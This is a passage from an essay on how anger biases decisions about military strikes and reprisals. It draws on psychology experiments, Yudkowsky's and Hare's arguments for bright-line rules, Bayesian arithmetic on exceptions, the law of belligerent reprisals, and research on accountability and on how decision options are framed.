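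Most people chose diplomacy even in a hurry. The experiment had no group without instructions, so it can't show whether haste made people more aggressive or reflection made them less so. The country had not attacked the United States, and the air strikes were aimed at its armed forces, so neither revenge nor the killing of civilians was an obvious issue. In a separate part of the experiment, participants were also more likely to choose air strikes when told that they had already threatened the country with military consequences, which is another reason for the minister not to commit herself early.

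How she spends the wait also matters. Grimm and Mengel's students filled in a questionnaire, but a minister who spends the afternoon watching film of the bombed station may be angrier by the evening. Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012), in *Flies on the wall are less aggressive*, compare brooding over a provocation to pouring petrol on a fire. They tested an alternative called self-distancing, in which a person replays the event as an observer would see it.

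Ohio State University's *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions, Study Finds* (2012) describes two experiments. In one, an experimenter repeatedly interrupted 94 students during a difficult word puzzle and scolded them for not speaking up. The students then replayed the scene in their minds for 45 seconds. Those who watched it from a distance felt less angry afterwards than those who relived it through their own eyes or had no instructions about how to view it. In the other, 95 students received similar abuse from a supposed partner and could later blast that partner with noise. Those who had distanced themselves chose shorter and quieter blasts.

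Forty-five seconds is short enough to be practical even in a crisis. But these students were annoyed with someone who was rude to them, while the minister is angry about forty deaths. She might picture the scene from a distance and still conclude that the bomb-makers deserve to die.

In an emergency, a decision-maker may have to skip most of these questions. Ten minutes of reflection adds little risk if she expects a bomb to go off within a week, but if it will go off within the hour, the police may need those ten minutes to clear the station. She might then have time only to ask whether there is a milder option and to say her estimates aloud so that someone else can object to them.

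### Answers that look honest

The invented defence minister's motive is easy to detect because she knows what she wants and answers frankly. Real officials may do neither. In Fincher and Tetlock's experiment, few people who chose the violent prison gave the violence as their reason, and the Zurich punishers' ratings of their own retributive motives did not predict how they punished. If people often can't identify such motives after acting on them, they may not identify them beforehand either.

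People also tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. An official who answers all five questions to her own satisfaction may become more confident in a biased judgement. If she knows in advance which answers look bad, she may also give the good ones without meaning to lie. It may be better for a colleague to ask the questions, preferably without explaining what each one is for.

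Some of the questions depend more on self-knowledge than others. The defence minister has to imagine how she would feel to say whether an arrest would disappoint her. The question of how many deaths she would accept to prevent a gas explosion only requires a number, which a colleague can compare with the number she accepted for the strike. Written estimates are even easier to check, because anyone can see whether she has changed them.

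The experiments tested only techniques that resemble parts of these questions. Their participants faced rude partners, stingy offers and hypothetical crises, with no career or country at stake. A technique might help more when anger is strong, because there is more bias to correct, or a very angry official might be unwilling to try it.

A person can also answer every question satisfactorily and still be wrong. The interior minister has no wish for revenge, but with ten neighbours in the house he would have approved a strike that met his standard by only five lives. If the announcement would actually have saved ten lives instead of 15, the strike would not have met that standard.

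## Rules and procedures that do not depend on self-knowledge

A minister planning an air strike who can't tell whether anger has affected her judgement can still obey a rule against bombing houses with families in them. She can also ask people who do not share her anger to review the plan. Neither step requires her to know why she wants the strike. Both can fail, because a rule may forbid the rare act that would have saved many lives, and the reviewers may turn out to be as angry as she is.

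### The argument for a bright line

A bright-line rule forbids an act in advance, without weighing the case at hand. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, answers the objection that obeying such a rule is irrational when breaking it would do more good. He suggests that people evolved to believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe and then to use it for themselves. If so, ambitious people will think that their taking power would benefit the tribe whether or not it would, so their belief is weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes identifying the behaviour that the flaw produces and forbidding it.

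Yudkowsky words the rule to forbid seizing power for the good of the tribe even when the benefit is real. If the rule applied only when seizing power merely seemed to benefit the tribe, an ambitious person would reply that in his case the benefit was real. An equivalent rule for the minister would forbid bombing an occupied house even if the strike is the lesser evil.

Yudkowsky defends such rules on the grounds that people who judge each case for themselves end up doing more harm. The philosopher R. M. Hare had developed a similar view in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes a critical level of moral thought, where people work out what would have the best consequences, from an intuitive level, where they follow simple principles they have learned to hold firmly. Human beings are short of time and information and tend to favour themselves, so Hare thought they should mostly use critical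 thinking to choose their principles in calm moments, then keep to them. He thought an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do all its thinking at the critical level. Yudkowsky likewise would not apply his rule to an artificial intelligence that made well-calibrated estimates.

His evolutionary story is speculative, and it concerns power rather than revenge. But the argument depends only on people often seeing a justified exception where there is none, and the experiments on anger give some support for that. The same reasoning could favour the opposite kind of rule. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate the harm they do to others by benefiting themselves. Without a rule permitting self-interest, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Similarly, a government that always found excuses not to protect people might need a rule requiring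 it to act. Whether a ban is the right rule depends on which mistakes people make and how much harm each does.

### When an exception looks warranted

Suppose officials propose crossing a moral line 10,000 times, and 1 per cent of the proposals are warranted. A calm judge and an angry judge each recognise 90 per cent of the warranted proposals. The calm judge mistakes 2 per cent of the unwarranted proposals for warranted ones, while the angry judge mistakes 20 per cent.

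| | Calm judge | Angry judge |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted proposals that look warranted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unwarranted proposals that look warranted | 198 of 9,900 | 1,980 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a proposal which looks warranted is warranted | 31% | 4% |

The calm judge rarely mistakes an unwarranted proposal for a warranted one, but unwarranted proposals are so common that they still make up more than two-thirds of those that look warranted to her. When a proposal looks warranted to the angry judge, that judge should expect to be wrong about 24 times in 25.

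The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

*chance that it is warranted = b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)*

Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of all proposals that are warranted, t is the share of warranted proposals that look warranted, and f is the share of unwarranted ones that do. With t at 90 per cent, the answer varies greatly with the base rate:

| Base rate | Calm judge (f = 2%) | Angry judge (f = 20%) |
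|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 31% | 4% |
| 10% | 83% | 33% |
| 30% | 95% | 66% |

If advisers have already discarded the bad proposals, the base rate may be fairly high and a calm minister can usually trust what she sees. But nobody knows the true base rate, and it depends on which cases she compares hers with. She might choose strikes on bomb-makers who were about to attack, while a critic might choose every occasion on which a leader has called it necessary to kill civilians. An angry minister is likely to choose the comparison that suits her.

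Whether a ban is better than case-by-case judgement depends on the stakes as well as on these percentages. Suppose each unwarranted crossing leads to a net loss of ten lives. If the calm judge approves everything that looks warranted, her 198 mistakes lead to a net loss of 1,980 lives, and her 90 correct decisions make up for this only if they save an average of at least 22 lives each. The angry judge's correct decisions would have to save an average of 220 each. Below those figures, a ban would save more lives than the judge, so even a strict consequentialist would favour it.

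### The rare emergency

The same arithmetic counts against an absolute ban, because if each warranted crossing saved a city of 100,000 people, even the angry judge would save far more lives than she took. When philosophers stipulate that killing one person will certainly save five, a clever reply is that no human being can be in a position to know this. Yudkowsky calls this reply a "dodge", because the world sometimes does force such choices on people. He points out that every legal system embodies some answer to how many innocent people it may jail in order to jail the guilty.

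One way to allow for emergencies is to set a very high threshold. A government might consider crossing the line only if thousands of lives are at stake and two intelligence services have separately confirmed the plot. Suppose the angry judge then mistakes 1 per cent of unwarranted proposals for warranted ones and recognises only half of the warranted ones. Among 10,000 proposals, 100 of them warranted, she approves 50 correctly and 99 wrongly. A proposal she approves has a 34 per cent chance of being warranted, slightly better than the calm judge managed without the threshold, but she misses half the real emergencies.

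The threshold works only if anger can't easily push the estimates over it. The number of lives at stake is a forecast, and a minister who raises the prospect of a nuclear attack can make it high enough to pass any threshold. Confirmation from a second service is harder to invent. Officials can also redefine the act. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. An interrogator who accepted this could believe that he had never come close to torturing anyone. A ban on bombing occupied homes leaves less room for redefinition than a ban on "disproportionate" strikes.

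Another way is to keep the ban absolute and expect an official who breaks it in an emergency to say so and accept judgement afterwards. The legal scholar Oren Gross calls this "official disobedience". In the German kidnapping case, for example, Wolfgang Daschner, a senior police officer in Frankfurt, put his order to threaten the kidnapper in writing. In 2004 a court convicted him but gave him only a suspended fine. The English sailors who ate the cabin boy were sentenced to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. In both cases the authorities upheld the ban but imposed a lighter penalty because of the circumstances.

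Public judgement would discourage officials from breaking the rule for convenience, but it may do less to stop someone who wants revenge. The punishers in Zurich spent their own money to hurt selfish players, and an angry official may likewise think breaking the rule is worth a fine. After a bombing, a jury might be as angry as she is. If she is wrong, the verdict will also come too late to help the people she has killed.

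### Reprisals in the law of war

Lawyers have long tried to distinguish force used to uphold the law from force used for revenge. A belligerent reprisal is an act of war that would normally be unlawful, but which a state may commit to make an enemy stop breaking the law. If one side shoots prisoners, for example, the other might threaten to use a forbidden weapon until the shootings stop. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, lists seven conditions that a lawful reprisal must meet:

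| Condition | What it is meant to exclude |
|---|---|
| The enemy has already broken the law | A first attack presented as a response |
| The aim is to make the enemy comply | Revenge |
| The government gives reasonable notice and publicly calls the act a reprisal | Secret punishment |
| Other ways of securing compliance have failed | Harm that was not necessary |
| The reprisal is proportionate to the original violation | Escalation |
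| The government itself authorises it | Soldiers avenging their comrades |
| It stops once the enemy complies | Punishment for its own sake |

Only the condition about the aim depends directly on motive. Outsiders can check most of the others without knowing what any leader felt. The conditions about giving notice and stopping are especially useful. A government that wants compliance has to tell the enemy what to stop doing, whereas one that wants revenge may prefer surprise and has no reason to stop when the enemy gives in. Churchill's proposal to avenge Lidice included an announcement only after the bombing.

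The proportionality condition fits enforcement less well. If the aim is compliance, the right amount of force is the least that will make the enemy comply, which might be much less than the original violation. Measuring the response against the original wrong is closer to retribution, though it sets an upper limit.

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats a supposed reprisal that fails the conditions as an act of revenge. This legal classification can be wrong about motive. A government may forget to give notice but still want only compliance, and a vengeful government with good legal advice could meet every condition that outsiders can check.

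States have gradually restricted who and what may be the target of a reprisal:

- In 1929 they protected prisoners of war.
- In 1949 they added the wounded and sick, medical staff and buildings, and civilians in occupied territory.
- In 1954 they added cultural property.
- In 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they added all enemy civilians, civilian property, the natural environment and whatever a population needs to survive.

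Moir gives several reasons for the change. Reprisals tend to hit people who had nothing to do with the original violation, and they often lead to counter-reprisals instead of compliance. Governments also abused the permission, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission described in 1948 as "a convenient cloak for disregarding the laws of war". In terms of the invented example, too many unwarranted reprisals looked warranted to the governments that ordered them, so states banned reprisals against more and more kinds of target instead of relying on the list of conditions.

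Evidence on whether reprisals work is limited. Researchers studying Afghanistan reported in 2010 that after international forces killed two civilians in an incident, insurgents carried out about one extra attack over the next six weeks. These killings were not reprisals, and no one had promised to stop them if the insurgents obeyed the law, so the finding shows only that killing civilians can provoke more violence.

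### States that kept the option

The protocol has 174 parties, but they have not all accepted the ban on the same terms. In the 1977 vote on the relevant article, 77 states were in favour, 16 abstained and only France voted against. Britain later made the one clear reservation. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain considers itself entitled to take measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid. It promises to do so only to make the attacks stop, and only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning and a decision has been made "at the highest level of government". It also promises to keep the measures proportionate, to respect the 1949 conventions, and to stop when the enemy does.

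France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations. Germany and Italy, for example, said they would respond to serious and systematic violations by all means admissible under international law. The protocol prohibits reprisals against civilians, so Moir finds it unclear whether these statements preserve any right to them. Germany's military manuals have since forbidden such reprisals, and Egypt has called the ban absolute. France's 2022 manual says that civilians must never be the object of reprisals, although France has also argued that the protocol's ban on reprisals against the environment does not yet bind states outside the treaty. An Italian manual of 1991 forbids reprisals against civilians "except in case of absolute necessity", which restores the lesser-evil exception that a bright-line rule is meant to remove.

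The United States has never ratified the protocol, and its 1995 naval handbook said that American forces could take reprisals against enemy civilians outside occupied territory. The current Defense Department manual calls the protocol's bans counterproductive because they remove "a significant deterrent that protects civilians", but it also says that even lawful reprisals are unlikely to be effective. Those views are compatible if threatening reprisals works better than carrying them out, as philosophers have argued about nuclear retaliation. But a threat may not deter anyone for long if the government never means to carry it out.

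Other states outside the treaty include India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye. The ban binds them only if it has become customary law, which applies even to states that have not signed a treaty. Moir thinks it more likely than not that it has, but that Britain and the United States have objected so consistently that it may not bind them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists civilians among those against whom reprisals are always prohibited, but its study of customary law found the evidence too mixed to say that custom forbids such reprisals during hostilities. In wars within a state, however, the ICRC holds that no party has any right of reprisal. On this view, if the defence minister is fighting an armed group at home, she cannot defend a strike on its neighbours as a reprisal.

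### When accountability helps

A government can also require officials to explain their judgements to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when this reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and judges how people reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

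A 1983 experiment by Tetlock shows why timing matters. Participants read the evidence from a criminal case. Those who did not have to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdicts avoided this mistake. Those who found out only after reading the evidence still made it, presumably because they had already formed an impression and could only defend it.

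Few of the audiences that ministers face meet these conditions. In an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck 2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People who know what their audience thinks often move towards its view, sometimes without noticing. People who must answer for something they have already done put most of their effort into proving their critics wrong, and become more rigid. Tetlock's example is President Lyndon Johnson during the Vietnam War. According to the review that Beck and Tetlock discuss, people who think an audience has no right to influence them may also assert their views more strongly or stop trying.

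This matters in the week after a bombing, when the defence minister answers to a parliament and a public that she knows are furious. If she moves towards their view, accountability will make her more vengeful. An inquiry after the strike would mostly make her defend it. In the 1998 anger experiment, participants who expected to justify their answers were less affected by an unrelated film. That result is therefore encouraging only for accountability to the right kind of audience, such as a review board that has said nothing about the bombing and questions her before she announces a plan.

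The board would have to do more than check whether her reasons are respectable, because people can use a respectable reason to disguise a retributive choice. It could ask which options she rejected and why, and compare her current estimates with her earlier ones.

### Judging the method or the result

Experiments generally favour judging people by how they reached a decision rather than by the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who expect questions about their methods search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and are less likely to put more resources into a failing project. One explanation is that people who expect to be judged by results become anxious, which makes them think less flexibly.

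Participants in these experiments usually did not know what their questioners considered a good method, so they tried to think in a way that anyone could accept. Officials in real organisations often do know, and can satisfy reviewers by following the approved procedure even if it is a bad one. Patil and colleagues also suspect that tone explains some of the results. Participants in the process groups typically discussed their thinking in an interview, which may have made them feel respected. A minister may react differently to a demand that she justify her view than to a request to help colleagues understand it.

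A strike is also hard to judge by its results because no attack follows whether it destroyed the bomb or there was never a bomb. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers 2011), a chapter on intelligence agencies, includes this among several objections to scoring analysts on accuracy. Another is that analysts can defend an exaggerated forecast by saying that it is worse to underestimate an enemy than to overestimate one. That may be true, but if an analyst raises q for this reason, the minister counts the stakes twice when multiplying q by the number of lives at stake. A board could ask the analysts for the probability they would bet on and leave the cabinet to weigh the two mistakes.

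Tetlock and Mellers still consider records of accuracy useful. Peer reviewers may miss errors because they all think alike or are afraid of their superiors, and a dissenter may damage her career. If an agency records how accurate its analysts' forecasts are, it can later reward her for having been right. This would work better for an agency's many routine forecasts than for a single strike.

### Independent review and dissent

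An independent reviewer can help a great deal, even if she is no wiser than the minister. Return to the 10,000 proposals, and suppose that a crossing needs the approval of two judges who make their mistakes independently:

| Who must approve | Warranted proposals approved | Unwarranted proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One angry judge | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
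| Two angry judges, independent errors | 81 | 396 | 17% |
| An angry judge and a calm one, independent errors | 81 | 40 | 67% |

If two angry judges make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 4 per cent. Real colleagues share some mistakes but not all. Two ministers who have read the same briefing and attended the same funerals will make many of the same mistakes, so a second signature may be a much weaker safeguard than it appears. They would do better to each write down an estimate before hearing the other's view.

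Officials can also arrange for disagreement. The political scientist Alexander George recommended "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for different options in a balanced debate while the leader keeps her own views to herself. Tetlock thought this a promising subject for research, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of one of his papers, but that doesn't establish that it works. The method fits the finding that people think harder when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. If the defence minister opens the meeting by saying that she favours the strike, her advisers lose that advantage.

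Telling someone to play devil's advocate may not be enough. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that people produced more and better solutions to a problem when someone truly disagreed with them than when someone only played devil's advocate. A cabinet considering a military strike may therefore benefit more from including a minister who opposes it than from assigning a supporter to argue against it. But the experiments measured the quality of ideas, and their participants were not angry or deciding whether to kill anyone.

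### Keeping the wronged from deciding

Courts do not let a victim's relatives sit on the jury. The Zurich experiment partly supports this practice, since victims spent more than observers on secret punishment. But observers also paid to punish secretly, so excluding victims would reduce the personal interest in the wrongdoer's suffering without removing the wish for retribution.

The principle is harder to apply after an attack on a whole country, because almost everyone who could decide belongs to the group that was wronged. The government could ask an ally to examine the estimates, though the ally may know less about the threat, and its own people would not be the victims if its assessment was wrong. The government could also exclude from the decision only those with the closest connection to the attack, such as a minister whose brother was at the station.

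An official could also withhold facts the board doesn't need, giving it the four estimates, the evidence for them and the list of alternatives without saying which group is involved or how many people that group has already killed. This would do for the board what the question about the gas tank is supposed to do for the minister. It would work well for estimating how many people live in the house or whether a missile would destroy the bomb, but badly for estimating q, because the group's past attacks are some of the best evidence that it will attack again. A second panel that knows the group's history could estimate q.

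### What goes on the list of options

Advisers influence a decision by choosing which options to show a leader. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 proposal by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, begins with a scene from the film *A House of Dynamite* in which a president has minutes to respond to a nuclear attack and receives a card listing a few ways to retaliate. The proposal reports that in experiments, many people choose not to launch when that option is explicitly offered, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. Some of this is unsurprising, since people generally pick from the list they are given. But a real president can always decline to launch, so leaving that option off the card should make no difference to a careful one.

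They recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options, along with non-nuclear responses and ways to signal restraint. They also want checklists, independent challenges and deliberate delays to counter the pull of "righteous punishment", and training in how to weigh such enormous losses. Slovic had also written a 2025 article with Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory, *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises*.

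Making restraint visible may not be enough. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the survey about bombing Iran, participants could always choose the ground war, yet adding a smaller bomb to the list still increased support for a nuclear strike. The paper warns that advisers could manipulate leaders in this way, deliberately or not, and calls for decision aids that reduce the danger of deceptive comparisons. Requiring leaders to justify themselves might not help with this problem, because choosing the smaller bomb is easy to explain. Patil and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to justify their procedures fell for the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

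One remedy would be to compare each strike separately with not striking before comparing the strikes with each other. Leaving the smaller bomb off the list could be much worse. When the larger bomb was the only one listed, 27.6 per cent of respondents chose it. If each answer had been a president's decision, an average of 552,000 civilians would have died per decision. With both bombs listed, more respondents chose a nuclear strike, but the average would have been about 137,000 because most of those who wanted the larger bomb switched to the smaller one. These averages leave out deaths in the ground war and the possibility that any use of a nuclear weapon would lead to others.

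The defence minister's list could be simpler, with the same kinds of estimates for the strike, an arrest, evacuation, further surveillance and doing nothing in one table. Then she couldn't approve the strike without seeing that an arrest might do nearly as much good and kill far fewer people.

Delay is harder to arrange for nuclear weapons. If the enemy might destroy a country's missiles on the ground, a president who pauses to verify the attack may lose the chance to use them, and an enemy who knows about the pause may be more tempted to strike first. A country with missiles on submarines can wait, because those missiles would survive the attack and the country could still retaliate the next day.
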